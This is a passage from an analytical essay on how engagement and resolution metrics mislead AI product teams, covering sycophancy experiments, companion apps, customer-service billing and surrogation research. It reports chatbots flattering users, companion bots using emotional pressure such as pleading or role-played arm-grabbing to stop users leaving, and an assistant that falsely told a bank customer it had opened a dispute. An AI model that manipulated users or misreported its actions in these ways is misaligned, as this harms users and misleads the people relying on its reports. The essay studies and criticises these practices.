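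This is a small effect on one of many measures, which the researchers had preregistered as exploratory rather than as one of their four main outcomes. On three of those four, the sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly. These were how understood people felt by other humans, their intellectual humility, and how favourably they rated themselves compared with the average person. On the fourth, people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group.

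Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because people compared their friends with the chatbot. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to lower satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the gap separately from the flattery, so it can't rule out other explanations. Another limitation is that about 16% of those assigned to a chatbot didn't finish all the sessions, though the rate was similar across the three versions.

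Users rated the sycophantic chatbot more helpful in session after session. The harm, if it is real, appeared in their conversations with other people, which no chatbot company records, so a dashboard would not have shown it.

### When people want something more but like it less

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how a company measures satisfaction over time. Asking people to rate the product again after a month can give a different result from counting how often they return.

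*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 2,028 UK adults. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend might, while the least was formal and impersonal. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated it after each conversation.

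In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the formal versions more. They never found the warm versions significantly more helpful. Developers who collect ratings after a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm model once they know it well.

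The wish for more contact did not fade in the same way. People with warm versions felt on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the difference grew over the month. At the end, they also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version rather than a formal one, one extra person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

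A company that tracked ratings over the month would have seen the novelty wear off, while tracking users' desire to return would have shown continuing success. The study can't show exactly how often people would return on their own, because participants were asked to come back each weekday. It also concerns friendliness, which can exist without flattery.

The warm versions did not make people measurably better or worse off. The difference in emotional health between the warm and formal groups was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average effect is likely to be very small. Attachment and engagement both peaked at a moderate level of warmth and were lower for very warm versions. The typical model released in 2025 was closer to the moderate setting than to the others tested.

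### Why heavy use doesn't prove harm

OpenAI had evidence about heavy users a month before it released HH, from a study with the MIT Media Lab of 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that those who used it longest ended the month lonelier than the others, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. They also scored higher for problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. These results are adjusted for people's starting scores.

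The study by Fang and colleagues can't show that heavy use caused the bad outcomes, so it is weaker evidence against treating time spent as a sign of benefit than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different types of conversation, but they did not assign the amount of use, which ranged from about 1 minute a day to about 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove that effect. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the heaviest users would have been better off without one.

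The random assignment provides a little evidence the other way. People given a more expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. Yet OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with the MIT researchers, reports that the expressive voice did not lead to worse outcomes than text. If the extra minutes were very harmful, some of that harm might have shown up here. But the difference was less than two minutes a day, and talking aloud may have had benefits that offset any harm.

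### Replies to a goodbye

Experiments on companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, provide clearer evidence that a company can increase use without giving people anything they value. Some of these apps delay goodbyes, unlike Meta's chatbot, which began saying goodbye too soon after it was trained to earn hearts.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had GPT-4o pose as a user of six apps. In 200 conversations on each app, it chatted briefly and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it. The audit doesn't establish whether the companies intended this. Several of the apps host characters written by users, and a clingy reply may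 reflect how the character was written.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes before being prompted to say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate study, 1,137 other people each read one of the replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

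| Reply to the user's goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

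Every manipulative line increased the number of messages, and enjoyment did not explain any of the increases. Some people stayed because they were curious, and others sent more messages because they were angry. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed polite. A system that counted messages would have recorded these people as unusually engaged.

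A company that tracked who deleted its app would probably detect the problem with replies that pleaded with departing users or described grabbing their arm, because these made people want to stop using it. It would be less likely to detect the problem with replies hinting that the app had one more thing to say. Those replies kept people longest, but people were no more likely to intend to stop using the app than after a neutral farewell. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed that the hint prolonged conversations and made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than they did after a normal goodbye.

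The second study measured what people thought they would do after reading one short exchange, so it may underestimate how irritating the trick becomes with repetition. Participants in the live test also hadn't chosen when to leave and had no existing relationship with the chatbot, so we can't tell from these results how a regular user of a companion app would respond over several months.

### Whether return visits show that a product helps

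OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company tracks return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is a reasonable argument for most uses, because coming back takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people usually stop using a tool that wastes their time. OpenAI's analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found that emotional engagement was rare, so most return visits are presumably for ordinary tasks such as drafting a letter. The experiments on flattery, warmth and goodbyes all concern personal conversations or companionship, so they don't test whether someone who keeps returning to a coding assistant is better off.

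If most visits are for ordinary tasks, the overall return rate will reveal very little about the people the product harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which led to wrongful-death suits. These case reports can't establish how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis, but they describe people who came back every day for hours at a time, which makes return visits a poor warning sign. In a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, far too few to noticeably change the overall return rate.

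Users' wishes matter even when experts think a different product would be better for them. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and a team including Stanford psychiatrists judged it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. By October, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and had circulated a growth target. Altman had also announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The disappointment doesn't show that GPT-5 was worse for these users overall, but losing a companion they valued was bad for them.

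In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. OpenAI's plan to let users choose among personalities would respect this preference, but it probably wouldn't reduce sycophancy.

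It is also not obvious that a company should overrule such a choice. Feeling understood is a benefit, and people often go to friends for it. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* does not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes willingly hand decisions to others. The high ratings it found for some risky conversations may partly reflect a real wish to defer. A developer therefore needs a better reason to ignore what users say they want than its own opinion of what is good for them.

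The experiments suggest some better reasons. When flattery discourages someone from apologizing, it may harm the person who was owed the apology, who never gets to rate the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' participants thought they were getting objective advice, so their high ratings rested partly on a mistake. And when someone has just said goodbye, letting them go respects their stated wishes, but a metric based on messages or minutes rewards the company for ignoring those wishes. None of these reasons applies to an adult who knows that a chatbot is flattering them, enjoys it, and harms nobody by listening.

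## Counting solved problems in AI customer service

In customer service, a return visit is usually a bad sign. Someone who contacts a bank about a hotel charge wants the charge removed and would rather not talk to the bank again. A good outcome is therefore easier to define than in a conversation about a friendship. Companies still struggle to count solved problems because the evidence often lies outside the chat. A refund may never arrive, and an unhappy customer may phone a week later or change banks without complaining.

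### Six measures and the people they miss

| Measure | What it counts | Who is missing or miscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection rate | People who looked for help but never opened a support case, for example because they read a help page | People who gave up, and people who would never have contacted support anyway |
| Containment rate | Contacts that end without transfer to a human | People who gave up, believed a wrong answer or phoned instead, all of whom count as successes |
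| Resolution rate | Contacts that meet the vendor's definition of solved | Depends on the definition, but often people who left without complaining |
| First-contact resolution | Problems solved with no callback, transfer or follow-up | People who never followed up because they had given up |
| Repeat contact rate | Customers who come back with the same problem | People who gave up, or came back by a route the company doesn't check |
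| Satisfaction score | How customers rate the contact | Everyone who skips the survey |

Vendors don't use "deflection" consistently. My AskAI's *What is Containment Rate?* (2026) reserves the word for contacts that never become a support case. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* uses it for any conversation kept away from human staff, and Lazzaro (2026), in *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate*, treats deflection and containment as the same thing. Two companies that both report 60% deflection may therefore have measured different things. Deflection in My AskAI's sense is also partly guesswork, because a company can't see how many readers of a help page would otherwise have called.

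First-contact resolution can count an appropriate transfer as a failure. Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters* defines the metric to exclude any case that is transferred, so a chatbot that recognises a fraud case and passes it to a specialist within a minute fails on this measure, even if the specialist solves the problem at once.

Repeat contact probably comes closest to measuring an outcome, since people rarely call twice about a problem that has gone away. For this reason, Marshall recommends tracking it alongside the resolution rate in *What is AI resolution rate and how to measure it*. But the company has to recognise when someone who calls on Thursday already used the chat on Tuesday about the same problem. If its chat and phone systems keep separate records, it will miss many of these people.

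### What happens when a company hides the route to a human

In a hypothetical week, 1,000 customers contact a company's AI assistant. The assistant transfers 300 of them to a human, and the other 700 chats end without a transfer. Of those 700 customers, 420 have their problem solved, 180 give up, and 100 try again through another channel, such as the phone.

The containment rate is 70%. A resolution rate that counts every customer who left and did not come back is 60%, because it includes the 180 whose problems were not solved as well as the 420 whose problems were. The assistant solved the problem for 42% of customers.

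The team has promised to raise containment, so it moves the "talk to a person" button to the bottom of a menu. The following week, 850 of 1,000 chats end without a transfer. Of those 850 customers, 430 have their problem solved, 300 give up and 120 try again elsewhere.

| | Button visible | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 70% | 85% |
| Resolution rate based on silence | 60% | 73% |
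| Solved by the assistant | 42% | 43% |
| Repeat contacts as a share of contained chats | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| Solved by the assistant, or by a human after transfer | 69% | 56.5% |

The last row is based on the assumption that human agents solve 90% of the cases they receive. They solve 270 of 300 in the first week, for a total of 690 solved cases, and 135 of 150 in the second, for a total of 565. So 125 fewer people get help at the first attempt in the second week, although every other row has improved.

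Even the share solved by the assistant is misleading here, because it leaves out customers the company used to help by transferring them to human agents. The result would hold even if the 90% figure were much lower. Hiding the button removed 150 transfers and added ten solved chats, so fewer customers get help overall if human agents would have solved more than ten of those 150 cases, or about 7%.

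The repeat contact rate improves only because the team divides by contained chats, which grew slightly faster than repeat contacts. Repeat contacts rose from 100 to 120. Dividing by all 1,000 contacts would show a rise from 10% to 12%.

The silence-based rates also assume that the company can link a phone call to an earlier chat. If it can't, the people who tried again look silent too, and the silence-based rate equals the containment rate in both weeks.

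Hiding the button does save money. If a contact with a human agent costs $8, the company saves $1,200 on transfers and spends $160 on extra repeat contacts, for a net saving of about $1,040. That saving would shrink if some of the customers who gave up took their business elsewhere.

### How four vendors define a resolution

Vendors of AI support agents use the customer's confirmation, a period of silence, a model's assessment, or some combination to decide whether a problem is solved. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out the rules for Fin, an agent from the software company Intercom. The table compares them with those in HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, Ada's *Resolution rate optimization* and the billing documentation that Zendesk introduced in May 2026.

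| Vendor | What makes a chat a resolution | When the vendor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help | On confirmation, or after a period of silence |
| HubSpot | The agent shares a source or takes an action, and the customer triggers no handoff to a human | 72 hours after the customer's last message |
| Zendesk | The customer asks for nothing more, and a language model judges from the text that the request was satisfactorily resolved | After 72 hours of silence |
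| Ada | A model judges the chat relevant, accurate and safe, and no human took over | When the chat ends, or after 24 hours idle (72 for email) |

For companies that use Fin with another firm's helpdesk software, Fin sets the period of silence at 24 hours.

Dana is the bank customer whose assistant promised to open a dispute but never did. Her chat would probably count as a resolution under at least three of these definitions. She thanked the assistant, and Fin treats a reply such as "Ok thanks" as confirmation. If the assistant had linked to the bank's policy, the chat would also meet HubSpot's test, since she never asked for a person. For Zendesk's model, the transcript would show a correct explanation followed by a satisfied customer.

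Ada is more likely to notice the missing dispute. Until February 2025 it checked an agent's accuracy only against written help content, but it now also considers the tools the agent uses to act on other systems. This helps Dana only if the model compares the promise with what the tools did.

The definitions also differ on returning customers. Fin cancels its charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. Dana would more likely phone the bank about her interest charge, and the rule doesn't mention phone calls.

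HubSpot makes a conversation's resolution status final after 72 hours, even if the customer later complains or asks for a human. If the customer replies to an email thread after that, the thread reopens, and another resolution uses more of the buyer's credits. HubSpot describes this as paying for separate problems solved over time. But the cutoff is based on time, so HubSpot could apparently charge the buyer twice for the same problem if the customer writes back about it on the fourth day.

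A vendor can define a resolution more strictly in its marketing than in its billing. *AI Resolution Rate* says a conversation is resolved when the customer does not need to contact support again, and claims that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions". Yet Sher confirms that a customer who leaves frustrated, without asking for more help, counts as an "assumed resolution" and costs the buyer $0.99. The exception is when Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a human.

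The rate can also change because the vendor changes its method. On 10 November 2026, Ada began gradually introducing a new assessment. The company warns that a buyer's resolution rate may go up or down even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The new assessment also excludes spam and bare greetings. If a company had 600 resolutions in 1,000 chats, and 50 of the rest were spam that had counted as unresolved, excluding them would raise its rate from 60% to 63.2%. Past chats keep their old classification, so a chart that runs through November may show a jump even though customers' experience stayed the same.

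### Paying for each resolution

These definitions matter more when money depends on them. Fin costs $0.99 per resolution, and HubSpot has charged $0.50 since April 2026. Zendesk gives each buyer an allowance and deducts resolutions from it. Sierra, another vendor, agrees on the criteria with each buyer in advance.

Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that charging for outcomes aligns the vendor's interests with the buyer's, because the vendor earns money only by completing a task. It contrasts this with older support software, which companies license per human agent. The vendor of such software loses revenue if its AI works so well that the buyer needs fewer staff. This is a good argument, and paying per resolution also seems better than paying a flat fee per chat.

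The vendor's interests align with the customer's only as far as the definition of a solved problem reflects what the customer needs. If a problem counts as solved when the customer stops replying, the vendor earns as much from someone who gives up as from someone who was helped, and nothing from someone who asks for a person. The reward is therefore most misleading when the assistant is failing and a transfer would help.

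If every contained chat in the 1,000-contact example included an answer, nobody asked for a human in the chat, and the repeat contacts came by phone, hiding the button raises the company's bill from $693 to $841.50, at $0.99 per contained chat. The extra $148.50 buys ten more solved problems, at $14.85 each. The average cost per solved problem rises from $1.65 to $1.96.

In this example, the buyer hid the button and the vendor only profited from it. Vendors also have reasons not to exploit the rule, since a buyer whose customers complain can switch to a competitor. Fin, by default, hands frustrated customers to a human at no charge.

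Charging only for full resolutions creates the opposite problem, because the vendor earns nothing for a useful handoff. In Intercom's example of a disputed transaction, Fin might gather the facts and update other systems before a human confirms the result. Intercom now charges for such handoffs when the buyer has set them up in advance as part of a procedure. This removes a reason to keep the customer away from staff. But a billed "outcome" can then be a problem that nobody has solved yet, so a buyer can't use the invoice to count solved problems. Zendesk charges nothing when its agent helps and a human finishes the job.

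Zendesk also charges nothing for a "contained resolution", where the customer stopped replying but the language model did not classify the request as resolved. Among these four vendors, this rule gives buyers the clearest protection against paying for customers who gave up. But it depends on a model that reads only the text of the chat, and AI judges can rate a fluent wrong answer as a good one. Zendesk would also earn more if the model were too quick to classify requests as resolved.

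### What a buyer can check

Fin lets buyers see every conversation they paid for and set a hard limit on spending. Ada shows the model's reason for each verdict and has a button for disagreeing, but the buyer's feedback helps improve the classifier without overturning the verdict. Sierra's approach at least lets the buyer negotiate before being billed.

Sher states that Fin never charges if the customer asks for a human at any point, but the same page describes an exception for buyers who have Fin collect information before a handoff. If a customer asks for a person, receives a request for more details and then goes silent, the chat counts as resolved and the buyer pays, even though the customer probably gave up on reaching a human.

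In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, a customer called bosbeest complained that Fin still counted a chat as resolved after staff had stepped in to help. The customer believed that Intercom had stopped charging for these chats. Intercom replied that it had described the rule incorrectly at an event, and that a reply from staff does not cancel the charge. The charge depends on whether the person in the chat asks for more help, so it still applies if staff correct a wrong answer before that person complains.

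A buyer can learn more from its own records than from the vendor's judgments about which chats were solved. It could take 100 billed chats at random and check each customer's account and later phone calls. In the week with the hidden button, it would find about 51 solved, 35 abandoned and 14 repeated. A sample this small has a margin of error of about ±10 points, but that is precise enough to show that far fewer than all the billed chats were solved.

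The buyer may not be very keen to check whether problems counted as solved really were. At $0.99, an abandoned chat costs much less than an $8 conversation with a human, so a lenient definition of "solved" can suit both companies. The customer loses most from it and has no say in the contract.

### Commonwealth Bank's 2,000 calls

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, relied on a support metric when it decided to cut jobs. In June 2025 it introduced an AI voice bot to screen incoming calls and direct them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe* adds that the bot handled identity checks and balance enquiries and had reportedly reduced calls by 2,000 a week. In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles.

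But staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It said its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The bank offered the 45 employees their existing jobs, other roles or redundancy. According to the union, managers admitted that they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review,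 also reports that the bank conceded calls had risen.

Both claims about calls could be true if the bot dealt with 2,000 calls a week while something else brought in more than 2,000 new ones. In that case the bot was useful, but the bank mistook avoided work for a fall in total work. Alternatively, the bot may not have reduced calls at all, and may even have caused some repeat calls. The union says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about its call volumes, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

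The claimed reduction was also small compared with the bank's total. Microsoft, which supplies the bank's current system, describes a contact centre that handled 50,000 phone calls a day. Over five days that is 250,000 calls, so 2,000 is 0.8% of the weekly total. Normal variation from week to week could hide a change of that size or produce one by chance. The bank could have measured the effect by sending a random half of callers to the bot and the rest to the old phone menu, then comparing the staff time each group needed.

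Reversing the cuts did not undo all the damage. One of the 45, Kathryn Sullivan, had worked at the bank for 25 years and had helped test its chatbot's answers. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that Sullivan chose not to return. A bank needs people with that experience to judge whether its assistant's answers are good.

The bank continued to use automation. Microsoft reports that the new system handles more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month, and that in May 2026 it "resolved end-to-end" about 84.6% of the enquiries that customers brought to self-service messaging. The bank also expects a human to take over when a customer's words suggest that they are vulnerable.

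Microsoft doesn't define "resolved" or give an earlier figure to compare with the 84.6%, though the rate may reflect a much better service. It could be close to a containment rate, and it might not account for customers who later phoned. It also covers only messaging, so it doesn't show whether the voice bot reduced calls.

Commonwealth Bank has since cut many more jobs. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports a union count of more than 1,000 job cuts in 2026, many of them in technology, while the bank says over 500 of those affected have moved to other roles. These cuts are poor evidence for or against the voice bot, since most of the roles described have little to do with answering customers' calls.

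### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, claimed that its AI could do the work of around 700 customer service agents. According to ITPro, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in 2025 that the company planned to bring in more human agents without fully reversing its AI strategy. Customers would be able to choose between basic AI support and a premium service with human staff. According to Information Age, Klarna had already rehired some of the staff it replaced.

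The figure of 700 measures work, which is easy to confuse with results. If a company calculates it by dividing the assistant's chats by the number a typical agent handles, an assistant that needs three chats to solve a problem appears to do three times as much work as one that solves it in a single chat. The claim could therefore have been accurate even if some customers got worse service.

Hiring people again doesn't prove that the assistant failed, either. Klarna kept it, and a company might reasonably use AI for most questions and employ people for the rest. But the two-tier plan would make the AI's resolution rate harder to interpret. If customers with difficult problems choose a human, the assistant will receive easier questions, and its rate will rise even if its answers stay the same.

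### Customers who don't try again

A bad chat can also affect whether a customer uses the assistant again. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,566 consumers and business customers that the research firm Gartner ran in February and March 2026. Only 27% said they would give a chatbot another chance after it had let them down, and 87% said that access to a human is essential when a company uses generative AI for customer service.

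The survey asked people what they would do, and some of the other 73% would probably relent if the phone queue were long enough. But even a weaker effect would distort the metrics, because customers the assistant fails stop appearing in the company's data.

Suppose 1,000 customers each need help once a month, and an AI assistant always solves the simple problems of 600 of them but never the harder problems of the other 400. In the first month it solves 60% of problems. If all 600 return in the second month but only 108 of the other 400 (27%) do, the solved share rises to 85%. The assistant hasn't improved, and the 292 customers who didn't return to it have switched to phone support or left the company.

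Gartner also found that 49% of customers would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest contact with a company, but only 7% had used one. Its analyst Eric Keller attributes the low use to bad past experiences. That is probably part of the explanation, but Gartner asked whether people would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, so some of the gap may come from companies that didn't.

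Customers were also about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot. Companies see almost nothing of these conversations. If someone asks ChatGPT about an airline's refund rules and gives up after a wrong answer, the airline may see only that one fewer person contacted support, which looks the same as successful deflection.

### Making the assistant do less

Keller recommends that companies start with problems their chatbot reliably solves, give customers a visible way to reach a human, and expand only when the results justify it. Nurture Boss's work on requests involving dates suggests that a narrow focus can improve results, although its gains came in offline tests, which don't measure how many tenants got the appointment they wanted.

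Keller's approach can make a dashboard look much worse even when more customers get their problems solved. Suppose that, in the week with the visible button, the company restricts its assistant to problems it usually solves. The assistant transfers 550 of the 1,000 customers straight away and keeps 450, of whom 405 have their problem solved, 30 give up and 15 try again elsewhere. Containment falls from 70% to 45%, and the share solved by the assistant falls from 42% to 40.5%. But if human agents still solve 90% of the problems they receive, they solve another 495, and the total rises from 690 to 900.

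This costs more. At $8 per human contact, 250 extra transfers cost $2,000, and 85 fewer repeat contacts save $680. Ignoring any change in the vendor's bill, the company spends an extra $1,320 to solve 210 more problems, or a little over $6 each. Some companies would decide that a solved problem isn't worth $6, but a team that looked only at containment would never consider the question.

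## How metric targets shape what product teams build

Targets influence a product before anyone tunes it, because teams compete for engineers and budget by promising to improve a metric. Work that would help users without improving the metric tends not to get staffed or funded.

### From a target to a work plan

The team at Dana's bank has promised to raise its assistant's average grade this quarter. Suppose one engineer wants a week to write a warmer sign-off, which should add 0.5 points, and another wants a month to make the assistant confirm that a dispute exists before telling the customer it does. The AI judge already gives chats like Dana's a 94, so this check can't raise the average much and could easily lower it. If the assistant has to admit in 40 of 10,000 chats that it couldn't open a dispute, and the judge gives those chats 70 instead of 94, the average falls by about 0.1 points.

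A manager who ranks proposals by expected points will fund the sign-off. At the next performance review, the engineer who wrote it can show a rising chart. If the other engineer had built the check, a month's work would have shown up as a small loss. Next quarter both engineers will probably propose something like the sign-off, although nobody at the bank decided that missing disputes don't matter.

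Lenard Lim, who has worked on product teams at a money-transfer company and a large technology company, describes in INFORMS's *Beware the Metric Trap* (2025) a real team whose main target was the number of referral invitations users sent. One of its experiments filled in email addresses automatically, and another added pushy prompts. The team met its invitation goals, but activation, meaning people starting to use the product, did not change, and some users were annoyed. Lim recommends counting referrals who become active users, a measure that the automatically filled addresses would not have raised.

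### When paying for results backfires

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. The paper's model shows when such neglect would occur.

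An employee divides effort between a measured task, *m*, and an unmeasured one, *u*. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. The employee adds effort to the measured task until one more unit would be unpleasant enough to offset the bonus. Because people enjoy working up to a point, the employee also does some unmeasured work, stopping when more of it would no longer be enjoyable.

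To see what a bonus does, suppose each unit of effort on a task raises the cost of further effort on that task by 1, and raises the cost of further effort on the other task by *k*, a number between −1 and 1. If the employer increases the bonus by 1, the changes in effort must satisfy

Δ*m* + *k*Δ*u* = 1 and *k*Δ*m* + Δ*u* = 0.

Measured effort therefore rises by 1/(1 − *k*²), and unmeasured effort changes by −*k*/(1 − *k*²). If *k* is 0.5, measured effort rises by 1.33 and unmeasured effort falls by 0.67.

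The result depends on *k* being positive, meaning that the two tasks compete for the employee's time or attention. If *k* is zero, the bonus doesn't change unmeasured effort. If *k* is −0.5, doing one task makes the other easier, and unmeasured effort rises by 0.67. Most product teams have a fixed number of weeks in a quarter, so their tasks usually compete. But if a target led the bank's team to build a searchable record of everything the assistant's tools did, the record might help the team raise the grade and also make missing disputes much easier to find.

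With these costs, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes

α = (*B*ₘ − *kB*ᵤ) / (1 + *r*σ²(1 − *k*²)).

*B*ₘ and *B*ᵤ are what one more unit of effort on measured and unmeasured work is worth to the employer, *r* is how much the employee dislikes risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. If the measurement is perfect (σ² = 0), *B*ₘ is 1, *B*ᵤ is 3 and *k* is 0.5, the formula gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The employer should then offer no bonus, even though the measured work is valuable. A company in this position can't solve its problem by buying a more accurate AI judge for the task it already measures.

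Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, even though the completion date is easy to check. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to write into a contract. Commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify quality, and bonuses or penalties for timing are common. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because homeowners also often change the design halfway through, which the economists acknowledge would make a deadline hard to enforce.

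Few product teams receive cash for each point on a dashboard, but promotions, budgets and extra staff can have the same effect as a bonus. In the model, an alternative to weaker rewards is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The first person can then have strong incentives because they have no other tasks to neglect. An AI company could give a growth team a target and pay a reliability team a fixed salary.

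This protects the second team's time but not necessarily its influence, because both teams may be changing the same chatbot. For example, OpenAI had a separate team for ChatGPT's tone, but that did not stop the GPT-4o update.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Holmstrom and Milgrom's employee knows that unmeasured work matters but neglects it because it doesn't pay. Managers can also forget that the measure and the goal are different. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) called this surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. In an AI team, one sign would be a manager reporting that "quality rose by two points" when only the AI judge's score did. In their two experiments, surrogation was most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less common when it depended on several.

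Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, tested whether a company's culture also matters. Eighty online workers, acting as managers, read a short business case and made decisions about it. Akinyele randomly assigned them to a culture that stressed either control or flexibility, and to either fixed or performance-based pay. Participants received $2.50 for taking part and could earn up to $9 in total.

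Participants with performance pay surrogated, or treated the measure as if it were the goal it stood for, significantly more than those with fixed pay. The type of culture made no significant difference, but an experiment with about 20 people in each of the four groups could easily miss a moderate effect. Reading a paragraph about a rigid company is also very different from working at one for years. The finding on pay is stronger, though some participants may have favoured the measure to earn more money while still understanding what it stood for.

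*Surrogation*, a later accounting study, found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers treat it as the goal it was meant to represent, even when their pay didn't depend on it. A company that displays a score on an office screen may therefore change how its staff think about the product without setting a target.

A well-known business example is the American bank Wells Fargo, whose employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. According to a Harvard Business Review article republished by the NZ Herald, the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and it tracked this by counting the products it sold to each one. Employees then pursued the count at the expense of the relationships. Surrogation is only one possible cause. The bank also set demanding quotas and paid staff for sales, so an employee who understood the strategy could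 still have had reasons to open fake accounts.

Removing a bonus should stop employees who chase a measure for the money, but those who have come to believe in the measure may carry on. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers surrogated less if they had helped select the strategy. In Akinyele's account of that experiment, joining the discussion without helping to make the choice did not necessarily have the same effect. A bank that wanted its engineers to remember what the assistant's grade was for might therefore explain the goal to them and also let them help choose it.

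### Test results that nobody acts on

These theories assume that people act on their metrics. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports that many AI teams have trouble acting on theirs. Between February and May 2025, the researchers interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They included engineers, designers, data scientists, researchers and marketers, at organisations from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies. Most used existing models rather than training their own. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts, and the team grouped the codes into themes.

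Seventeen of the 19 participants collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts, 13 ran automated tests and 12 relied on "vibe checks", informal trials to see whether the product felt right. Only three were actively using AI judges. One, who wrote characters for a creative-writing assistant, kept a large spreadsheet of outputs and scored each out of ten for how much it sounded like a real person.

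Seventeen participants in a study by van der Maden and colleagues described a "results-actionability gap", in which a team has results but can't turn them into improvements. Some results were too vague. When one team tested its chatbot with a young Black woman, she found it patronising. The team accepted this, but didn't know whether to change the instructions, the length of the answers or the persona. Other results were precise but hard to trace to a cause, because a product may combine a model, a prompt, a document search and dozens of settings. One participant said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very difficult to improve if you don't know what caused it.

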